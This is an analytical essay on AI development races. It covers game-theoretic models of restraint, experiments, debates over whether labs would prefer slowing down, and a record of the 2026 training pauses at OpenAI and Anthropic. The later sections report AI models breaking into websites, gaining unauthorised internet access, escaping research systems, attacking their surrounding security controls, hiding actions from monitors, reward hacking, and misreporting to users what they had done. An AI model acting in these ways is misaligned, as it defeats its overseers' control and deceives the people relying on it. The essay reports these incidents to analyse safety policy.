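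Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) note in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that adding a reciprocating firm, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, does not make these short races safer. The firm notices its rival's unsafe conduct one step too late, and the winner takes the whole prize. This resembles the hidden lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Restraint depends on how quickly a firm can respond and on how much a small lead is worth.

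Han and colleagues also consider safe firms that give up some of their own progress to slow down unsafe ones, for example by reporting them to the media or refusing to share research. If this punishment is strong enough to halt both the punisher and its target, safe conduct spreads whenever it is better for everyone. In the example, that means at any risk above 33%, compared with 78% without punishment. However, firms may also punish unsafe conduct when the risk is low, which holds back useful innovation.

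In long races, where the final prize is far away, firms care more about what they earn at each step, and safe and reciprocating firms do well. If the chance of a setback is small, they may even be too cautious, and everyone would gain from more risk-taking. Much of the harm in these models therefore comes from the fear that a decisive prize is close, whether or not it is.

### How people play the race

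In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of people played a version of this race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level, but a winner who had played unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end.

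A player's best choice depends on whether its rival responds to unsafe moves. With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are safe for nine rounds get 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 6.8 each. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round wins the whole prize at a 10% risk and is worth about 99. If the rival instead copies the player's last move, a single unsafe round at the start of the race leads to a tie and is worth only 54, so the player does better to stay safe.

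The participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%. Their choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict what they chose. They were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so or when they had fallen behind, and they tended to play safer when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test only the effects of risk and risk attitudes, so the findings about rivals are exploratory and another experiment should test them.

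These results support the idea that rivals respond to each other, which tacit restraint requires. But rivals can copy recklessness as easily as caution, and players seemed to respond more to each other than to how dangerous the race was. If companies behave the same way, a company that acts safely first may influence its rival more than new evidence about the danger does. However, strangers playing for small stakes in an experiment are a poor guide to how managers of AI companies would behave, because those managers have advisers, shareholders and years to think.

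### Why catastrophe deters in one model and not in another

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan concludes that a larger shared catastrophe does not make anyone less willing to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster also hits both firms, but it deters them. The results differ mainly because the models differ in what a firm can do after its rival has moved.

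Tan's game ends as soon as one side deploys AGI, so neither side is held back by the expectation that the other will respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any moment and see each other do so. A leader that slows down removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead, and may remove it for good if the rival then paces. If a firm speeds up, its rival soon races too, so the firm gains only a small lead. Second place is also worth more than in Tan's model, because the firm that is behind keeps earning profits.

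Ordinary AI development looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because companies release new AI systems every few months, compare them with their rivals' and decide again how fast to go. Tan's model fits a single step that would settle the contest. The industry could move from one situation to the other. Abraham and colleagues' repeated game shows how restraint that has worked for years could fail when both sides think the next step will be the last.

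If a company believes that its next model will win the race for good, the threat of a rival's response next year will do little to restrain it, even if that belief is wrong.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Fudenberg and Koh's model and the RAND model each have only two players. More players make restraint harder, because each has to expect all the others to hold back. In the example above, the leader needed a 17% chance that its rival would join in. If the payoffs stayed the same but two rivals had to join in, and they decided independently, each would need to be about 41% likely to do so. With four rivals, the figure is 64%. Han and colleagues also find that in short races with more than two teams, there is no longer a range of risks in which firms choose safety by themselves. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe firm, which then wins.

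Firms may be less likely to act unsafely when some have many more competitors than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races in which a few firms compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct was much less common than when all firms had the same number of competitors. A few well-connected firms could therefore influence the whole industry. But the simulations used at least 100 firms, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI.

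*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had groups of two to five language models play the race from the human experiment. The effect of adding players varied from one model to another. The models could often recite the rules but were worse at tracking the state of the race and calculating payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how the hazard depends on capability and where the safety level is. If one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other 0.4, the second will race, and the first can only hope to change the second's mind.

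The model optimistically assumes that safety improves at the same speed whether the firms race or pause, without anyone paying for it. In practice, safety research needs staff and computing power, and a company may prefer to let its rivals pay for work that protects everyone. If safety research stopped during a pause, *g* would be close to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the cutoffs would rise to about 1 and 2, so a constant hazard of 0.9 would no longer be enough to sustain pacing. If companies instead moved their researchers to safety during the pause, the cutoffs would fall.

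In the model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a follower can race to catch up without adding risk. This is why the leader can wait for it. But if the follower is less careful than the leader, its system may cause a disaster first, even though it is less capable. The leader's pause then improves safety less and gives the advantage to the less careful rival.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is too pessimistic in one respect, because its firms ignore all the harm that a disaster does to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they gave some weight to this harm. Lawsuits, regulation or a chief executive's conscience could therefore help rivals slow down together even where their own losses from a disaster would be too small to make them do so.

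### Is this still action without coordination?

Tacit restraint falls between global coordination and independent action. The companies sign nothing and nobody has the power to punish them, so each slows down only because it expects to earn more that way. But between the two cutoffs, a company would race if it expected its rival to race, so it needs some reason to believe that the rival will respond in kind. A public promise, a visible delay or an outside evaluator can provide one. Non-binding talks can also help, because racing and pacing are both equilibria and the companies have to settle on the better one.

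Above the upper cutoff, the leading company has a reason to slow down even if its rival never does. This is the strongest version of the self-interest argument, but it holds only if the danger is great and the company has a lead it can give up.

Below the lower cutoff, the companies would not want an agreement either, since both earn more by racing. If the race endangers other people, only somebody who cares about them, such as a government, would want to stop it. A binding agreement between the rivals is most useful when both would prefer to slow down but neither can trust the other to do so, as in the RAND prisoner's dilemma, or when one of them could break away by developing AI in secret.

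## Do the people who decide agree on the danger, and would they prefer a slower race?

The danger of an AI system restrains only people who believe in it, so the pace can depend on whichever developer is least worried.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take an initiative that would affect all the others. Even if everyone cares only about the common good, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should when each person acts on her own judgement, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

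Suppose five developers consider a deployment that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one deploys is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. To keep the group's risk at 10%, each of the five would need an error rate of about 2%, and each of the ten about 1%.

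*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. If five developers put the chance of disaster at 2%, 8%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and deployment is worthwhile only below 5%, the developer at 2% deploys even though the average estimate is 15%. That developer ought to ask why four others with similar evidence held back.

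Developers' judgements are not fully independent, because they read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and use similar tests. The table shows how this overlap changes the chance that at least one of them deploys. The middle column assumes that the developers all share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Developers | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
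|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

When developers share the same judgement of the danger, they are less likely to cause a shared catastrophe, which takes only one harmful deployment. Shared judgements help less with ordinary accidents, because the damage grows with the number of faulty systems in use. The average number of harmful deployments among five developers is 0.5 in every column, but if the developers always agree, either all five deploy or none do.

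Agreement among developers is reassuring only if it comes from good evidence, because a shared mistake can also raise everyone's error rate. If all five rely on a test that misses the relevant fault half the time, the chance of a harmful deployment is 50%, compared with 41% if they judged separately.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people already face heavy pressure not to act alone, including loyalty to their group, punishment of dissenters and the habit of going along with others, so a rule to conform even more could suppress useful initiatives. The objection is reasonable in most fields, but in an industry where everyone is racing, going along with others favours speed. Companies also differ from the altruists in the original argument because they profit from deploying, so underestimating the danger works in their favour.

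### The saviour premium

A developer may accept that AI is very dangerous and hurry for that reason. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan adds this motive to his model of two rivals, in which whoever deploys first wins everything and an unsafe system harms both equally. If a developer thinks its own system is safe with probability π(self) and its rival's with probability π(rival), then leading is better than following by

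π(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (π(self) − π(rival)),

where *V* is the prize, *I* the investment and *D* the shared loss. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If both systems are equally safe, the term is zero. If the developer thinks its own system is safer, a bigger disaster gives it more reason to go first.

The next table uses the prize of 100 and investment of 10 from the earlier example. One developer's system is 80% likely to be safe. The last column shows how accurate beliefs would affect a less careful rival, an effect Tan does not discuss.

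| Shared loss | Advantage of going first if both are 80% safe | If the developer thinks its rival is only 75% safe | For a rival that knows it is only 75% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 120 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 570 | −435 |

If the shared loss is 1,000, a developer that believes it is one percentage point safer than its rival expects to reduce that loss by 10 by deploying first, which covers the whole investment. It would then deploy ahead of its rival even if the prize were worth nothing. If the loss is 10,000, believing it is a tenth of a percentage point safer is enough.

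The last column shows that a shared catastrophe can deter one of the two developers. A developer that knows its system is less safe should let the other go first if the disaster would be big enough. The saviour premium therefore does the most harm when both developers think they are the safer one, because at least one must be wrong and neither gives way.

Tan finds this reasoning in statements by three company heads. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described US-led AGI as the hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Such statements would also help a company that simply wanted to grow for commercial reasons, so they are weak evidence of what drives the decisions.

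OpenAI's charter once committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, so if it trusted no rival on safety, it would never have to stop competing.

### What leaders and staff say about the risk

In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that four of the people in the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. She therefore asks why it is so hard for them to coordinate.

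Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the people building AI in the United States increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Altman said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow. In September, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside the company about how far and how fast the race could safely go.

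Not everyone who decides is so worried. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in 2025 that most heads of the largest technology companies saw AI purely as a business and did not believe in AGI. By September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was openly talking about its arrival, according to Axios. But someone can believe that AI is extremely powerful without believing that it is extremely dangerous, which gives them more reason to hurry.

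A leader who says the risk is above 10% but keeps developing AI may think the benefits are worth it, and would then continue even without competitors. If he continues because he thinks rivals would build the technology anyway, he would welcome an agreement that slowed everyone. He may also not mean the figure literally.

### Is the race a disagreement or a trap?

In May 2025, Shulman and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. They were commenting on Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, which claimed that everyone might privately think the race was madness while nobody wanted to be the one urging caution.

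Barnett denied that companies face a coordination problem of this kind. He started from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner speeds up AI research until the gain in growth no longer justifies the added chance of extinction. Extinction would kill the companies' engineers and investors along with everyone else, he argued, and higher incomes and medical breakthroughs would reach far more people than the winning company's staff. He concluded that each company already weighs much of what matters to society, and that any company that hurries does so because it expects less risk or more benefit than its critics do.

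Jones's model can't settle the question because it has only one decision-maker and no rivals whose actions could undermine the decision. Barnett's argument also depends on developers bearing about the same share of the harm as of the benefit. A founder who owns a tenth of a company may receive an enormous part of the profits but can lose only his own life, so his share of the benefit may be much larger than his share of the harm.

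Shulman replied that each competitor counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already creating. Suppose a company expects a 20% chance of disaster from its rivals whatever it does. Cutting some tests would raise the total risk to 21% but put the company ahead, which is worth 15 to it. If it would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the extra percentage point adds 10 to its expected loss, so it cuts the tests. Its rivals then make the same calculation starting from 21%. Ten such steps raise the risk to 30% and add 100 to each company's expected loss, while each loses much of its gain when the next one overtakes it.

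A company can gain a lot from being slightly ahead, even if the race has no decisive final prize. According to Shulman, a company whose models are months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%. He also thinks several leaders fear what their rivals would do with AGI. He wrote that OpenAI was founded in large part because Musk feared Google's leaders having that power.

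#### Two people and a button

In reply to Barnett, Sharpe proposed a game in which both players agree on all the facts. Either can push a button that at first has a 10% chance of killing them both and otherwise pays the pusher $1 million. Each push raises the chance of death by ten percentage points for the next push.

Sharpe did not work the game out by hand, but it is simple once the players put a price on their lives. If each life is valued at $6 million, the first to push gains $0.3 million on average, which is an expected prize of $0.9 million minus $0.6 million for the risk of death. The other player loses $0.6 million on average and won't push afterwards, because a 20% risk of death would cost him $1.2 million for an expected prize of only $0.8 million. Each player therefore wants to push first, although together they lose $0.3 million. If they didn't know who would be quicker, both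 would promise not to push.

If they value their lives at more than $9 million, nobody pushes. Below $4.5 million, the first push is worth it for the two of them together. Barnett is right about both cases, because the selfish choice is also the best joint choice. Between the two figures, a person can gain by pushing even though the push leaves the two of them worse off in total, and this can happen even when they agree on the facts.

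The range grows as more people bear the risk. If eight bystanders share the danger with the two players and get nothing, a push is worth it for the group only when each life is valued below $0.9 million, but the players still push at values up to $9 million. If the bystanders share the benefits, as Barnett expects with AI, the range shrinks.

#### How much slower would they go?

The two men disagreed less than their opening positions suggest. Barnett accepted that a small lead can make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profits, and that companies would probably go more slowly without competition. But he doubted that competition made the actual pace much faster than the best pace for society.

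Shulman did not think most companies or governments would want an indefinite ban, even if nobody had to fear a rival. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 10% and still opposed a permanent ban. He thought most leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety work when they got close, if competition allowed it. In Gan's scenario, the pace that suits three rivals as a group adds more than four years. Both figures are much smaller than the delay that campaigners for a long pause have in mind, though neither is a measurement.

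Barnett also argued that the unilateralist's curse does damage only when the project is harmful, and that it helps good projects go ahead. He applied the same reasoning to vetoes. If five regulators could each block a beneficial system, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the system would have a 41% chance of being blocked. He added that politicians who slow AI down can get the credit while the harm from the delay is spread across the whole world.

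People who agree about the risk can still disagree about speed because they value different things. Barnett has written that he considers human extinction a credible but small risk, and that it would not destroy all value because the lives of advanced AIs would matter too. Somebody who holds this view should accept a faster pace than somebody who puts human survival above everything else. Barnett also stands to profit from AI through his company, Mechanize, although he says he formed his opinions before he had any stake in it.

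### A test of what companies want

Barnett suggested checking who was right by looking at what companies lobby for. If they want everyone to slow down but feel forced to race, they should be lobbying for international limits on AI while going as fast as they can themselves. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025, and took this as a sign that the companies did not want a much slower race.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter says the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Its main request, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace development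 deliberately.

The letter is evidence that some people in the industry are unhappy with the present speed. However, 267 of the 1,134 signatories had withheld their names in a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July. Shulman had judged a few years earlier that staff at AI companies, weighted by their power, strongly favoured racing. The number of signatures doesn't refute this, because one chief executive has more say over the pace than hundreds of engineers.

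The request is also limited to the ability to slow down, and a company can support building that ability without expecting anyone to use it soon. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right".

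Embedded evaluators, which Fudenberg and Koh also suggest, help only if both companies adopt them. Altman's promise therefore matters more than his agreement with the essay. But an evaluator helps sustain restraint only if the rival company learns what she finds, and admitting an evaluator doesn't oblige either company to slow down.

OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). By Barnett's test, these developments count against his 2025 conclusion, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. They don't show how much either company wants to slow down, since neither the letter nor the commitment to evaluators includes a speed.

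Barnett could also reply that the companies have changed their minds about the danger. If they race because they think the risk is low, they should favour a slower pace once the evidence of danger grows, and the summer of 2026 brought several alarming incidents. A change of mind would explain why they now support limits, but not why they say they can't slow down alone, because a company that had only misjudged the risk could correct its own speed. But some of them have paused work alone, which supports his account a little, although companies under pressure from rivals could also pause briefly.

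By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is the simplest form of the self-interest argument. If he is wrong about the danger, Meta can still pressure more worried companies to match its speed.

### Do the leaders want to hold back their competitors?

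Companies may support limits on AI because the limits would hurt their rivals more. If everyone had to develop at the same modest speed, the leading company would keep its customers with less effort because its rivals could not catch up. Required evaluations and audits also cost small companies a larger share of their income.

On this reading, leaders will favour a slowdown and followers will oppose it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have two of the strongest model families, fit this pattern by favouring a slowdown, and Meta, which has been trying to catch up, fits it by opposing one. Musk fits less well because he expressed support for a slowdown while xAI was also trying to catch up, though his three-word post doesn't commit him to anything.

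But genuine fear of a disaster would lead to much the same pattern. In models of racing, leaders have more to gain from slowing down than followers do. So we can't use the list of supporters to distinguish the two motives, and many leaders may have both.

Sharpe takes the worry about incumbents seriously but answers that many independent researchers also warn of the risks, and that much of the proposed regulation would apply only to the large companies themselves. Those warnings make the danger more credible, but they don't show why a company supports a particular rule. The second point depends on the rule, because a limit on the most powerful models restricts the leading companies most, while a costly licence for every developer protects them.

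Stronger evidence would be a company's support for a rule that took away its own lead, such as OpenAI backing a cap that stopped its next model while letting smaller companies catch up. The companies' public commitments had not gone that far by early October 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg's Meta and Amodei's Anthropic could both sign it because companies can accept all of these measures without agreeing on how fast to go.

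## Have AI companies slowed down alone, and why?

AI companies have sometimes held back models without waiting for their rivals to agree. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Two recent graduates had published their own replica of the full model by August, so the last months of the delay did little to limit access.

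Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first in a market that soon became worth billions. OpenAI's own delay in 2019 cost it almost nothing, because it had no products to sell then.

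### The delays of 2026

Companies announced many more delays in 2026, and some stopped training as well as release. From July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that models under test had done things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models broke into websites, though without significant consequences so far, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

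The table lists the year's main delays. Pretraining is the first stage of training a model. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and the company rewards good results.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Reason the company gave | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Too many tasks were faulty or rewarded cheating | Testing and repair of the tasks |
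| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Time to secure its research systems and extend monitoring | Smaller training runs and work on products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Better safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Smaller runs under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | About four weeks | The model's ability to attack computer systems | Some training and testing of the model |
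| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks for most of the training | Models had reached real systems during tests | Sale of models with safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained internet access | Security tests by AI agents |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Work on more capable models |
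| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Safeguards too weak for more capable models | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | Smaller research projects |

Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited this delay when he played down the need for an industry-wide slowdown.

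### OpenAI's pauses

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns.

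The new precautions slow OpenAI's research even after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A company with a fixed amount of computing power for both would therefore use about a sixth of it for monitoring. OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The pause had two causes: the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, and Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the breach. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that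 the framework, first published in 2023, required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI was therefore partly following a rule it had written before it knew what it would have to give up to follow it. Such rules can make a company more cautious than deciding case by case would, but the company can also change them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a way to extend its safeguards to more stages of training.

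By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

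The self-interest argument holds only if delay reduces the risk. These results suggest that OpenAI's safety work reduced it, but they don't show how much the extra weeks contributed, because they compare two different models rather than the same model before and after the delay.

OpenAI released Astra in early September but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. This caution had a downside for customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

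#### The September pause and its end

Later that month, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company first had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out, including through previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI repaired them.

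OpenAI did not need an outsider's approval to restart training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

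OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements could have thought in mid-October that the pause was still in force. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such lags make restraint harder to sustain. Three weeks is short compared with the lags in their examples, but it is almost twice as long as the pause.

#### The cancelled release

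OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The article also reported that the model was more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

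OpenAI gave up a finished product when it cancelled the release, a bigger sacrifice than a short postponement, but the cancellation did much less to slow development. According to Zeff, OpenAI decided to focus on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. In Gan's terms, the company avoided the state hazard of having GPT-6.1 Astra in wide use, but it still intended to take the next step and face the step hazard.

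### Anthropic's delays and the promise it dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for its safety measures, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which draws on reporting by TIME, Anthropic now commits to delay development only if it believes both that it is the leader in AI and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

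Fudenberg and Koh found that a company gains by slowing down alone under conditions close to these two, a lead and a serious danger. Anthropic's old promise would have applied even when the company was behind. In February, Anthropic cut that commitment back to roughly what self-interest would support.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed its work several times that year. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two early cases. In February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model showed signs of learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty.

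That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

The longest delay was to Mythos itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article by a software developer, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result.

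After the summer's incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and paused its higher-risk training for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic said that slowing the whole field, unlike this kind of caution, would require coordination between government and industry.

#### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was not a response to any incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

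He also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company had also temporarily limited its own staff's use of one model.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from its training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves make the delay more likely to lower the risk.

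Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it.

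The best evidence that the delay was real is in Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay there. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

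Even with the delay, Anthropic was advancing faster than before. That autumn, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months, or about seven and a half months with a six-week delay.

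### What rivals did during the pauses

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause and ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic was postponing its pretraining for part of that time, but it also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

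These launches don't prove that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Building a model takes months, so a company that launched one in September had probably planned to do so long before OpenAI stopped training. But the launches show no sign of tacit restraint either, since a company responding to its rival's pause could have postponed its launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training at about the same time in the summer, but each had discovered serious incidents of its own, so the timing is weak evidence that either paused because it expected the other to. Anthropic found its incidents after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate. OpenAI's incidents therefore made Anthropic more careful by revealing a danger they shared, much as in Choi and colleagues' model.

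Learning of this kind can slow several companies at once, even if none of them trusts the others. But the slowdown is short, because each company resumes when it thinks it has fixed its own version of the problem.

### What self-interest would predict

A self-interested company pauses for as long as it expects the delay to reduce its own losses by more than the delay costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week delay costs $0.3 billion and removes four-fifths of the risk of a failure that would cost the company $20 billion. If the company thinks the risk is 1%, the pause saves an expected $0.16 billion and isn't worthwhile. If, after an accident, the company raises its estimate to 5%, the expected saving is $0.8 billion, so it pauses.

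After two weeks the risk is down to 1%. A second pause would save the company only $0.16 billion, less than the pause costs, so the company resumes. If the same failure would do $200 billion of damage to society, a second pause would save society $1.6 billion, about five times what it costs the company. A self-interested company should therefore pause after an accident but resume soon, while reducing the risk further would still be worthwhile for society.

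OpenAI's two training pauses fit this pattern well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach, but the pause came only afterward. Both pauses ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs. The company also kept serving customers during the August pause, as one would expect if it wanted to minimize lost revenue.

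The fit is less exact because the July breach mostly harmed Hugging Face and four other services rather than OpenAI itself. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such harm to others affects OpenAI's decision only through its reputation, the law or the consciences of the people who run it.

Anthropic's delays fit less well, because several came before any public incident. Some still have simple commercial explanations. Discarding three days of training costs little, and a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a poor product. The prospectus described postponing pretraining as a way to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. The owner has a commercial reason to protect them, because a thief who copied them would have the model without paying to develop it.

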